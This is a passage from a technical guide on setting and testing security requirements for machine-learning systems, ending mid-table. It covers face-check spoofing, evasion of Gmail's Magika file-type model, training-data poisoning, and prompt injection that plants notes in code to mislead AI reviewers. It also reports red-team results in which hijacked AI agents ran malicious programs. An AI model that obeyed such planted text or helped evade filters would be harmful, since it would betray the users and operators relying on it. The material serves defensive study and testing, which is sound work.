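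Europe already has a specification that laboratories can test against, CEN/TS 18099. According to iProov (2026), a vendor whose product passed, it allows a product to reject at most 15% of genuine users, and iProov's product rejected 1.3%. The specification therefore requires resistance to attack and also limits false alarms, though a bank would be unlikely to accept a check that rejected 15% of genuine customers. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification* reported that the international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in June 2025.

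ISO set up a joint group for this standard because biometric testers and IT security testers think differently. Hughes, an expert quoted in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, says biometric testers estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, whereas IT security testers ask, "did I get in or not?" An injection method that works will often work nearly every time, so a limit of 7% makes little sense. A better requirement is that testers find no repeatable method within a stated number of working days. The number of days then replaces the confidence level, because the testers are searching for a flaw, not drawing a random sample.

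### What a certificate leaves untested

FIDO sorts fakes into three levels of difficulty. Level A fakes, such as a photograph printed from social media, take a beginner up to a day. Level B fakes, such as paper masks and video of the victim on a screen, take someone proficient up to a week. Level C fakes, such as silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and the more sophisticated deepfakes, require experts or special equipment. Laboratories test six types from Level A and eight from Level B, but none from Level C. iBeta's $300 tests include silicone masks, which suggests that some Level C fakes may be within reach of an ordinary fraudster.

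Fourteen types may also be less varied than they sound, because FIDO counts photographs from two models of printer as two types. The laboratory must tailor four of the eight Level B types to the product's technology, which partly remedies this and makes the test somewhat like an adaptive attack. But the laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes and materials well in advance. A vendor could train its model on those fakes, and the result would then be little evidence of resistance to new ones.

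FIDO's examples of face fakes do not include objects that an attacker has optimised against the matching model, such as the printed spectacle frames in academic research. The test does not cover poisoned training data, and it leaves the authenticity of the identity document to a separate FIDO programme. This last gap matters for a bank because a fraudster whose forged document carries their own photograph will pass the face comparison.

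FIDO's check for differences by age, gender and skin tone is optional, and it covers only the rejection of genuine users. A certificate therefore does not show whether fakes of some groups succeed more often than fakes of others.

A buyer can fill some of these gaps by asking for the laboratory's report, which gives the IAPAR for each type of fake and describes how the laboratory made the fakes. The buyer has to ask the vendor, preferably before signing the contract, because the laboratory is allowed to send the report only to the vendor and FIDO.

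### A bank's face check

Suppose a bank lets customers who have lost their phones regain access to their accounts remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two. The likely attacker is a fraudster with a stolen document and pictures of the victim from social media.

The vendor reports that its product accepts 5% of the best fakes. By the formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, a fraudster who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting in at least once. If the bank wants to keep the chance to 5%, it has to solve the formula for *p*:

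*p* = 1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.51%

The product would have to be about ten times better, so it is probably easier to allow fewer attempts. With five attempts the bank could tolerate a *p* of about 1.0%, and with three about 1.7%. FIDO's own limits look weak by this standard. FIDO requires remote face verification to allow no more than five transactions, but at an IAPAR of 7% a fraudster would still have a 30% chance of getting in.

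Allowing fewer attempts causes more trouble for genuine customers, and the bank may underestimate how much if it uses the same formula. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of genuine attempts and the errors are independent, only one genuine customer in 8,000 will fail three times in a row. But someone with a ten-year-old passport photograph may fail every time, so the bank should measure how many genuine customers fail all three attempts rather than calculate it from the failure rate for a single attempt.

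A limit per account also does not stop a fraudster who moves from one account to the next. If 1,000 customers each face a 5% risk, the bank should expect about 50 stolen accounts. The bank needs a second limit on attempts from the same device or network, and an alarm when failures rise across many accounts.

### Why a working fake changes the calculation

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that one success doesn't make the next more likely. FIDO's test shows why this is often wrong. For each type of fake, the laboratory makes one fake of each of 15 people and presents it ten times. At the 7% level, the product may accept up to 10 of these 150 presentations. A product that accepts ten of the fakes once each and a product that accepts one fake all ten times both have an IAPAR of 6.7%, and both pass.

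Someone who gets in with a mask that works one time in ten will usually fail on the next attempt, but the owner of the mask that always works has a 100% chance of getting in again, 15 times the success rate in the test report.

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If one mask in 15 always works and the others never do, a fraudster with a single untested mask has a 6.7% chance of success however often they try, but the formula gives 50% for ten attempts. The bank's larger problem is a fraudster who can find out beforehand which fakes work. They may be able to practise on their own account, where failures do not count towards the victim's limit. Once a method works there, the first attempt on a victim may be very likely to succeed, and the fraudster can reuse the method or sell it.

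The bank's requirement should therefore limit repeat successes as well as the average, and testers should practise before they start counting. The version below has one column for presentation attacks and one for camera injection. The figures are again illustrative, except for the 1.7%, which is calculated from three attempts and a 5% risk per targeted account.

| Part | Presentation attacks | Camera injection |
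|---|---|---|
| Function protected | Only the account holder regains access through the face check | The same |
| Attack class | Printed photographs, video and deepfakes on a screen, paper and silicone masks | False video in place of the camera's picture |
| Attack budget | For each type: $300 of materials per fake, seven days, public pictures of the victim, practice on the testers' own accounts | Two specialists for 20 working days, with phones they control and accounts of their own |
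| Measure | Share of presentations accepted, for each type and each individual fake | Number of methods that succeed more than once |
| Threshold | At most 1.7% for each type; no single fake accepted more than once in ten presentations | Zero |
| Confidence level | 95% for each type | Testers use the full 20 days and record everything they tried |
| Behaviour on failure | After three failures or no answer, a trained employee checks the customer, who has no access until then | The same; the bank also suspends remote recovery within four hours of confirming a working method |
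| Retest | New model or threshold, a new kind of fake in use, or 12 months | New version of the app or phone software, a newly reported method, or six months |
| False-alarm limit | At most 3% of genuine customers fail all three attempts | At most 1% of genuine videos rejected as injected |

The testers must use the same settings for every row. The presentation test will cost more than FIDO's, because a lower threshold at a higher confidence level takes more presentations. If the bank can't afford the test, it can accept a higher risk, allow fewer attempts or require a second proof of identity. Each is a decision for the bank's management, and the written requirement makes it visible.

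### Requirements that do not concern the model's score

A model can pass all these tests and still fail because someone tampers with its training data, replaces its file or makes it stop answering. Requirements for these cases more closely resemble those for conventional software, and most have a simple pass or fail. The contract should also name someone responsible for each requirement. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides security work on learned models among eight roles, including a data engineer who looks after the data pipeline and a security engineer who handles testing and incidents, though a small vendor may give several roles to one person.

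**Provenance of training data.** *Security and Privacy* recounts that in 2015 an antivirus company that collected virus samples through a web portal accused a competitor of uploading harmless files as viruses to make the company's product raise false alarms. A suitable requirement is that the vendor record the source, date and labeller of every training example, and be able to remove all examples from any one source and retrain within ten days. An auditor can test this by picking 50 examples at random, asking for their records and ordering a trial removal.

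**Integrity of the model file.** The product should load only model files with a valid digital signature from the vendor, and two named employees should approve each release. A tester can change one byte of the file and check that the product refuses to load it. The threshold and the instructions given to a language model need the same protection, because changing either can alter the verdicts without changing the model. A signature proves who released the file but does not show that the model's training data were clean.

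**Query limits** should cover accounts, devices and networks. The product should also not reveal its exact scores, because such scores helped researchers copy Proofpoint's model. A bank should be careful about borrowing limits from another setting. For logins, NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has adequate fake detection. After that, each further attempt requires a delay of at least 30 seconds, and after 50 or 100 failures in total the system must disable the biometric. At an IAPAR of 7%, at least one of a hundred independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. NIST can allow this many attempts because it permits biometrics only together with a physical device, such as the user's own phone. The bank's customers have lost that device, so the bank relies more heavily on the face check. A strict limit also lets anyone lock a customer out by failing on purpose,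 which is another reason to offer a check by an employee.

**Logging.** For each decision, the log should contain the time, account, device, model version, threshold, score, verdict and final action. A tester can choose a decision from three months ago and ask staff to explain it from the log alone. Investigators would also like to keep the pictures, to run them through a new model when they learn of a new attack, but this conflicts with privacy. NIST's rules for logins permit some use of the samples for updating a user's template or for research, but require their deletion immediately afterwards. The requirement should specify which pictures the bank may keep (for instance, only those from confirmed fraud), for how long and on what legal basis.

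FIDO does not count a product's failure to respond to a fake as an error, because the impostor has not got in. That is fair in a laboratory, but in a bank the result depends on what happens next. If the app falls back on a code sent by text message, a fraudster who has taken over the victim's phone number only has to make the face check fail. The fallback must therefore be at least as hard to defeat as the check it replaces.

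Holding every undecided case can also let an attacker cause delays. *Security and Privacy* describes an attacker who floods a content-moderation service with images so that other harmful posts stay online longer. A mail gateway that holds attachments when overloaded would keep malware out, but a similar flood could stop a company's legitimate mail. The requirement should state the load the service must handle, the longest permitted delay, and who decides the held cases if the queue exceeds that delay. Testers can then switch off the model, submit a file that makes it time out or refuse, and overload it, checking each time that the system takes the specified action.

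## How to choose protections for the model and the system around it

Once a requirement states how much manipulation a product must withstand, its developers can meet it by strengthening the model, adding checks around it, having staff review its output or controlling the data it learns from. Some of the best public evidence on how to choose among these comes from Gmail. Researchers attacked a model in its malware filter, compared several ways to protect the model and helped Google's engineers deploy one.

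### The model that routes Gmail's attachments

Thorough malware scanning is slow and expensive, so Gmail does not run every scanner on every attachment. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage pipeline. A fast scanner first looks for signatures, which are features of known malware. If it finds none, the second stage identifies the file's type and passes the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents or one for Windows programs.

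Magika, a small neural network, identifies file types alongside older tools that use fixed rules. It reads 512 bytes from each of three places in a file (the beginning, middle and end) and calculates a probability for each type. Google added it because it was more accurate than the older tools for many types, and reported that specialised document scanners could then examine 11% more files. Google also uses Magika in Drive and Safe Browsing, and says it processes hundreds of billions of files a week.

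An attacker who makes Magika label a malicious PDF as a Windows program avoids the PDF scanner, and so has to fool only a small file-type model. A designer could easily leave Magika off the list of security components, because it does not judge whether a file is malicious. *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, acknowledged that because the model is open source, attackers might mislead it with small changes to a file.

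At the time of the study, Gmail used the same parameters as the published model, so anyone who downloaded Magika had white-box access to Gmail's model. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers misled the published model in 90% of cases. With more changes, they succeeded on every file in the seven common formats they tested, while keeping the files working.

Nasr and colleagues also sent a malicious PDF to a second Gmail account of their own, with Google's permission, and it arrived. This is weaker evidence than the laboratory result. Gmail also checks the file extension and appeared to send any PDF ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification, so the researchers had to remove the extension. The recipient's computer may not open a file without one. They also chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the signature stage would not stop it.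 The experiment shows that there was a way through the filter, but not that criminals could have delivered malware in bulk. The researchers do not report that any criminal used it.

### The defences compared

Google kept publishing new versions of Magika, which has over a million downloads a month according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). The researchers therefore looked for a private model for Gmail that would differ enough from the public one to resist transfer attacks. They assumed that the attacker knows how Google trains the private model and can collect similar data and train substitutes, but does not have the private model's parameters or any secret used in training.

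| Defence | Effect on transfer attacks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a new random seed | 35% success with 10 changed bytes and one substitute, against about 90% for a white-box attacker | Approaches the white-box rate as the attacker trains more substitutes |
| A different architecture | Lower success than with the same architecture | The attacker can train substitutes with varied architectures |
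| A secret choice of which bytes to examine | Much lower success with one substitute | Above 90% success with enough substitutes |
| Adversarial training | Resists changes up to the size used in training | Nearly 100% success for larger changes; lower accuracy on clean files |
| A public model altered to differ from the private one | Lower success if the attacker trains no further models | Fades as the attacker trains more |
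| A secret-keyed transformation of the input | 20% success with 50 changed bytes and 512 substitutes | Does not stop white-box attackers or very large numbers of queries |

The defences that need fewer resources share the weakness that an attacker can make up for not having the private model by training more substitute models. A change that fools several similar models at once will probably fool another one like them. When the private model examined a secret selection of bytes, the attacker could also work out the selection by sending probe files and studying the answers.

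In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model the right answers to them. Nasr and colleagues call it the most successful defence against evasion in general, but it was poorly suited to Gmail because it made the model less accurate on clean files. Training against 10-byte changes reduced that accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%. At 100 billion files a week, even the two-point fall would mean about two billion more misidentified files. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared models with and without defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The defended models averaged 88% accuracy on clean images and the undefended ones 94%, though the two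 groups may also differ in other ways.

Adversarial training makes more sense if the threat model can justify a limit on the attacker's changes, which it rarely can for malware.

Google deployed the keyed transformation. The software divides Magika's 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key, using one round of the encryption standard AES. A round substitutes some byte values for others and mixes them, so that a change to one byte affects several. The private model is trained and run only on scrambled files. Without the key, an attacker can't easily predict how a change to the file will alter what the model receives. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

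An attacker who trained 512 substitutes, each with a different key, needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. That is a large improvement on 13 bytes for 90%, but Nasr and colleagues admit that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort. An attacker can change more bytes, and enough changes mislead the model even if they are random. The 20% is also the success rate for a single file. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sent ten different files would have an 89% chance that the model misidentified at least one, though that file would still have to pass Gmail's other checks.

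The researchers also concede that an attacker who had the private model and its key would still succeed, and that one who could send a very large number of queries might too. The team that designed the defence also produced the figures, and outsiders may find a better attack. But the team claims only that having the public model gives an attacker no advantage, and it aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the filter.

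Other products may benefit less. Nasr and colleagues suspect the method works because file types differ so much that scrambled bytes still contain a usable pattern. A baggage scanner has to recognise much subtler differences, so the same treatment could ruin its accuracy.

### Is a secret key just concealment?

Security engineers are suspicious of defences that depend on secrecy. Kerckhoffs' nineteenth-century principle is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but argues that secrecy tends to make designs less robust in the long run, partly because fewer outsiders can find and report flaws. Nasr and colleagues make a similar case for publishing Magika. Their own study is weak support for it, since most of them worked at Google and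 could presumably have tested the model even if it were unpublished.

Gmail's defence follows Kerckhoffs' principle in form. Google has published the method, and the researchers tested it against attackers who knew it. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) had already proposed the same division between a public algorithm and a secret key for image classifiers.

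According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a key must also be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to extract information about it through queries. Replacing Gmail's key means retraining the model, because the model has learned to interpret bytes scrambled with the old one. Magika is only a few megabytes, so Google can probably retrain it quickly, but a company with a much larger model might not be able to.

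Queries may still reveal something useful to an attacker. An AES key has far too many possible values to guess, but the attacker needs only a substitute that makes the same mistakes, not the exact key. Nasr and colleagues do not report an attempt to recover the key from the model's answers.

Standard AES uses at least ten rounds, and its reputation for security depends on them. Gmail uses only one because accuracy fell sharply with more. Stronger scrambling would hide the file's structure from the model as well as from an attacker. Gmail's version therefore can't be assumed to be as secure as standard AES, and only tests can show how well it works.

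Earlier keyed defences give reason for caution. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reported that its keyed scrambling of images withstood adaptive attacks, including those by attackers who trained substitute models with their own keys. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues defeated a defence of this kind without knowing the key. Their attacker had the classifier's parameters. Google keeps Gmail's parameters secret, so the result does not carry over directly, but it suggests that the key might not be enough if those parameters leaked. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) criticises another defence for never defining the range of possible secrets, which makes its strength hard to evaluate.

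Concealing whether a model has a defence can also help. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks against image models, using 181 models in all, and found that attackers did best when the substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended. The right choice of substitute reduced accuracy by about 49 percentage points more than the wrong one against undefended CIFAR-10 models, but by only about 5 points more against defended ones. If file-type models behave similarly, Google helped attackers little by announcing that Magika now has a defence.

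According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not increased robustness. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, treat increasing the resources an attack requires as the proper aim. The two views can be reconciled by considering the size of the increase. Nine extra seconds will not deter an attacker, but having to train hundreds of models and still failing four times out of five might. For a given product, a specifier can settle the matter by stating the effort an attack must require in the units of the threat model, such as days, money or queries.

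Where the key is stored also matters. Gmail's key stays on Google's servers, but an antivirus program that runs on customers' computers has to include its key. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, used AI to help analyse five commercial endpoint products. Its paper *The defensive stack is exposed* reports that work that used to take skilled engineers weeks took days. A secret inside an installed product may therefore not stay secret for long.

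A secret key is sound engineering for a model on the vendor's own servers if the vendor can replace the key and claims only resistance to transfer attacks. In a product that customers install, a secret key is closer to concealment.

### Layers and the last word

Gmail had several layers of protection, but Magika helped decide which of them a file went through, so one mistake could let a file skip the most useful layer. A designer can reduce this risk without changing the model. If the extension, the rule-based tools and the model disagree about a file's type, the filter can send the file to the scanner for each type they suggest. The attacker then has to mislead all of them in the same way. If 3% of files caused a disagreement and each needed one extra scan, the number of specialised scans would rise by about 3%. An attacker could cause disagreements to overload the scanners, so the filter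 needs a limit on extra scans and a rule for files that exceed it.

The filter could also send a small random sample of attachments to every scanner. This would reveal misrouted malware missing from the scanners' statistics and show whether misrouting is becoming more common.

Adding a layer helps only if it stops attacks that the other layers miss. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of disguised malware. If their misses are independent, 1% gets past both. But if the second filter also misses 80% of the files that the first one missed, 8% gets past both, so the second filter adds very little. This easily happens when both were trained on the same labelled files. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the first filter's misses the second one catches, which may be far lower than its overall detection rate.

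Layers are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. For example, one can examine the code, another can run the program in isolation, and a third can check the sender's history. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for AI, told Help Net Security that some of these layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells layered products, so his advice is not neutral. But Gmail's extension check, a very simple rule, apparently stopped the attack on Magika from working on files that kept their extension.

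No model should be able to clear a file by itself. In the safest arrangement, any layer can stop a file and no layer can cancel another's alarm, but false alarms accumulate. If five layers each stop 1% of harmless files and their errors are independent, together they stop almost 5%. A designer can reduce the number of harmless files blocked by letting only the most reliable layers block a file and having an alarm from any other layer send it for a closer check.

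### Query limits and human review

Fenaux and colleagues expect query limits to stop most attacks that rely on repeated queries, but not transfer attacks. These limits also make it harder to discover a secret by submitting probe files.

Query limits are easier to apply to a paid scanning service than to email. Someone can query Gmail's filter by sending messages to their own accounts and seeing which ones arrive. A simple cap on messages would also affect ordinary senders. The provider would do better to look for many slightly different versions of the same attachment across accounts, but it would have to keep some record of past files.

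A human reviewer is useful because people and models tend to make different mistakes, but attackers can exploit the review process. ESET warns that attackers might steer an AI agent towards actions that need human approval and take advantage of the delay. The system should therefore keep a suspicious file inactive while the file awaits review, and give urgent cases a separate queue.

The reviewer also has to see all the text the model received. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails that contain long passages of harmless text in a font too small for people to read, including an entire romance novel in one email. The security company Sublime, which reported the tactic, had not seen it work. Someone reviewing such an email on a normal screen would not know why a model had classified it as harmless, so the review tool should reveal hidden text. It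 should also show the original file, because a language model's summary could repeat claims that the attacker planted in the file.

### Control of training data and feedback

None of these measures prevents poisoning. A keyed model learns a false label as readily as any other model. Al-Hussaeni's 2026 survey of more than 250 works matches attacks and defences to the stages of a model's life, from data collection to deployment. The same arrangement is useful for choosing controls.

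The attempts on Gmail in 2017 and 2018 are still among the best-documented cases of attackers trying to poison a security product. More recent incidents mainly show how hostile data or software could reach the training process. Much machine-learning software uses Python, so a vendor could install an infected Python package like those in the Hades attacks of June 2026 on a training computer, where it could alter the data or the finished model. A training system should install only approved versions of packages. Such malware also steals access keys, so the training system's keys should not also allow anyone to release a model.

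The emails with hidden text create a different risk, because a filter can learn the wrong pattern from them even if nobody is fooled. One contained an Adidas newsletter. If the filter retrains on that email with the correct label "phishing", it may start to treat the wording of real newsletters as suspicious. Vendors can reduce this risk by separating hidden text from visible text before training.

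Limiting each account's influence is a good start for protecting user feedback. Suppose a mail provider receives two million honest "not spam" reports a day, and a spammer with 20,000 accounts sends 50 from each, making up a third of all reports. If the provider counts no more than two a day from any account, the spammer's share falls to about 2%, assuming that few honest users send more than two. That may still be too much, because researchers made SpamBayes useless by poisoning 1% of its training messages. The provider can also give less weight to new accounts and to groups of accounts that always report the same messages, but then reports from honest new users also count for less.

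Training a model on its own verdicts is risky because one mistake can become a lasting one. In the airport example, a missed knife entered the training data as harmless luggage. The airport could instead train the detector on a random sample of bags that officers had searched by hand. This takes staff time and yields fewer examples, but the labels do not depend on the detector. A vendor that uses a language model to label suspicious code needs a similar check, since text planted in the code may influence the label.

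Before release, the vendor should test each retrained model on a fixed collection of attacks and harmless files that user feedback cannot change. If the new model does worse, the vendor can keep the old one while looking for the cause. These checks delay retraining, and Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining worked well against their simulated spammers. To respond quickly and still keep the checks, a vendor can block a newly discovered malicious file at once with a fixed rule, and check the data before the model learns from it.

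### Language models that examine hostile text

In the Cisco Talos article *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) calls malware authors' techniques for defeating automated AI analysis, which are still being developed, "AI-analysis evasion". Some, like GuardBreaker, exploit the way language models handle instructions.

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. When a well-written program looks up a customer's name in a database, it sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name only as data even if someone has typed a command into the name field. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text, including both the developer's request to look for malware and the file to be checked. The developer can put markers around the file and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. This helps, but the model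 has only learned to treat marked text differently and may not do so every time. ESET writes that today's models process trusted instructions and untrusted content "without dependable boundaries between the two".

Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) measured how much planted text can affect AI code review. In March 2026, the company found programs on its Workers hosting service that contained notes meant to persuade an AI reviewer that the code was harmless. It then added similar notes to 100 programs known to be malicious or abusive and tested seven language models in 18,400 calls.

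The effect depended on the model and on how much text the researchers planted. For one of the cheaper models, detection fell from 90% to 67%, so the number of missed programs more than tripled. With the most effective proportion of notes to code, detection across all seven models was 53%. Detection was even lower for very large files, at between 12% and 18% with or without planted notes, partly because some files were too long for the models to process in full. The test programs were all malicious, so these figures do not show how many false alarms the models would have raised at the same settings.

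Removing comments before the scan is an easy protection to add, because comments do not affect how a program runs. It would have removed the planted text in the Hades packages and in GuardBreaker, but not the message in the npm package that Koi found, which was in an unused line of the program. Planted text is good evidence of an attack, so a fixed rule should search the comments before the software removes them. The model can then examine the file with and without its comments. If the two verdicts differ, the file needs a closer look.

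A scanner's model can choose its verdict from a short list, and it does not need permission to delete files, approve releases or open network connections. ESET points out that agents which use other tools, such as programs for unpacking compressed files, give attackers more targets. Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful for investigating a complicated file, but limits the damage if a prompt injection succeeds. Google Cloud recommends treating the code under examination as untrusted input and combining fixed rules with guard models, which screen text for malicious instructions before it reaches the main model.

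A guard model that is itself a language model can make the same kind of mistake as the model it protects. *LLM as a Judge*, by Trend Micro researchers Burton, Shala and Das, reports that language models used to judge security risks missed some threats and could be tricked by hostile prompts. A second language model is still useful as a cross-check, especially if it comes from a different developer, but at least one check should not depend on a language model.

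ESET similarly advises that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that other models, other kinds of analysis and human experts should cross-check its verdicts. If the model returns no answer, further checks should follow. Before relying on such a tool, a buyer should find out what it inspects, where it sits in the chain of decisions and what happens when it refuses or can't finish. The table shows one way to turn this advice into rules.

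| Language model's result | Other checks | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Any result | Holds the file |
| Nothing found | Nothing found | Lets the file through |
| Nothing found | Suspicious | Holds the file for closer analysis; the model cannot overrule the alarm |
| Refusal, timeout or only part of the file examined | Any result | Holds the file, raises an alert and runs further checks |

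The last row also covers very large files. If only part of such a file reaches the model, the scan counts as unfinished even if the model found nothing wrong in that part.

Treating every missing answer as an alarm will also delay some harmless files. Legitimate software for biology or security research, for example, may contain text that makes a model refuse. If a company receives 100,000 harmless attachments a day and the model fails to answer for 0.1% of them, the system will hold 100 a day. The company can try a different model on these files and run them in isolation, then send staff only those that remain unclear. If one type of harmless file keeps causing refusals, the company should use a different scanner for it, because otherwise staff may get used to releasing such files without looking at them.

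## How to test resistance to attack, and what a mathematical guarantee adds

To find out how well these protections work once installed, someone has to attack the product and count how often the attacks succeed. The count depends on who attacks and how hard they try, so a test report has to describe the testers as carefully as the product.

### The order of a test

Testers begin with the threat model, which defines their access, their budget and what counts as success. The requirement for the email gateway, for example, specifies all three. The testers should record them, with the product version and the threshold, before the first attempt. Otherwise the vendor may adjust the threshold after seeing the results, or the testers may loosen the definition of success.

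Testers next examine the learned component. They can send it thousands of inputs an hour and see exactly where it goes wrong. According to a list of standards kept by KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, ETSI's technical report TR 104 066 covers how to generate attacks at this stage, how to decide whether one has succeeded and when to stop. It also states that security testing extends beyond the component, although tests of the whole system are outside its scope.

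The testers then repeat their best attacks on the whole system. Some will no longer work. For example, Gmail's check of file extensions apparently compensated for Magika's mistakes. Some failures appear only at this stage, such as when an overloaded gateway delivers a file that the model never finished examining.

At both levels, it makes sense to start with simple tricks, such as renamed files, padding or a comment that provokes a refusal. They take only hours, and criminals are known to use them. Reading the product's documentation also takes little effort. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence for language models that look up documents before they answer. The defence's effect came entirely from one indicator, which an attacker who had read the specification could reduce to zero by leaving out one formatting choice.

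Once a product withstands simple attacks, it is ready for adaptive ones, in which testers study how the defence works, design attacks against it and change their approach after each failure. These attacks can succeed far more often than existing ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an AI agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using prompt injections that tried to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, developed for this model, 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on another, so the 81% does not result from tuning the attacks to the tasks used for measurement.

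The report should give a result for each class of attack, with the worst first. CAISI measured five malicious tasks and found an average success rate of 57%, but both the success rates and the potential harm varied widely. Attacks often succeeded in running a malicious program on the user's computer. They succeeded less often in stealing and deleting the user's files, which would do great damage. An attacker does not choose a method at random, so an average over methods does not show how likely the attacker is to succeed. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) instead reports the attacker's best result across four families of attack. With small samples, a class may rank worst partly by chance, so testers should repeat it with fresh trials before anyone relies on the figure.

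Testers also need to repeat individual attacks if the product's answers vary. When CAISI tried each of its five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The rate reached only 80%, which suggests that some combinations of attack and task hardly ever work, while others work eventually.

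The testers should not depend on the developer. A developer's staff know the product best and should attack it first, but they have reasons to stop when their attacks fail. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, and neither organisation had built the model. A buyer who wants independent testers should require them in the contract.

### Why defences passed their authors' tests

Researchers have several times examined a group of published defences and broken most of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three of these exercises. In the first, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. The second found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on "obfuscated gradients". The third broke all thirteen of the defences it covered, which were published between 2018 and 2020. The researchers who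 proposed these defences had tested them and reported good results.

Obfuscated gradients explain many of the good results. A gradient-based attack uses the model's gradient to work out how to change the input so that the model makes a mistake. A defence can make that gradient zero, for instance by rounding the input, or make it vary at every step by adding randomness. The attack then fails and the defence is recorded as a success, but the model is still vulnerable, because an attacker can estimate the gradient in another way or prepare the attack on a substitute model that has no such defence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) adds that these evaluations are very sensitive to how the tester configures the attack, so a poorly chosen setting can also make a weak model look strong.

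Testers can catch some of these mistakes with simple checks. For example, an attack that can change the input without limit should nearly always succeed, because it could replace the input with a completely different one. If it fails, the attack is faulty and the test result is not evidence about the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contains a checklist of such precautions. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, testers should use adaptive attacks, try several kinds, and check that each attack has run long enough to stop improving.

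That advice led to AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings for testing image models. It made results easier to compare, and many models that had seemed reliable did much worse against it. But because the set is the same for every model, it cannot include an attack designed for a particular defence.

Even serious adaptive testing can miss a weakness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) looks at defences that protect training data against model inversion. The developers of one defence, NegLS, had tried several changes to the attack, but they did not combine two particular changes that together revealed a weakness. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings, so no tester can try them all.

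### Twelve defences tested again

The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to obtain forbidden answers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

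| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two defences that add instructions or markers to the text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| A model trained to resist prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Three filters that screen text for attacks | Not stated | Above 90% |
| A fourth filter of the same kind | Not stated | 71% |

Another defence relied on keeping a check hidden from the attacker. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Secrecy helped, but a buyer who saw only the 95% figure would overestimate how much of the defence's weakness came from disclosing the check.

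Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. On a selected subset, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Automated tests alone would therefore have missed weaknesses that people found. However, this compares one program with the best result from a crowd, so an average tester may not beat the program.

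Testers can also misjudge whether an attack worked. Many researchers leave that decision to a second model, which can make mistakes or be fooled. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. In a malware test, the equivalent check is to run the altered file and confirm that it still does its harmful work.

The study tested whether each defence could fail but did not try to measure how much effort a failure takes, which is an important limitation for requirements. The researchers assumed ample computing power, and against the filters they let the attack see a confidence score for each attempt. A gateway that hides its scores and blocks an account after 500 submissions might resist attack for longer. The results therefore refute a claim such as "almost no attack succeeds", but they do not show whether a product would meet a requirement with a fixed attack budget. The researchers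 also acknowledge that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, which are the kind that criminals mostly use.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports a similar result from another competition, in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least once against every one. But some models failed far more often than others. Attacks that worked against the more robust models often worked against the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with a limited budget could therefore start with attacks that have beaten the strongest comparable product.

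### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
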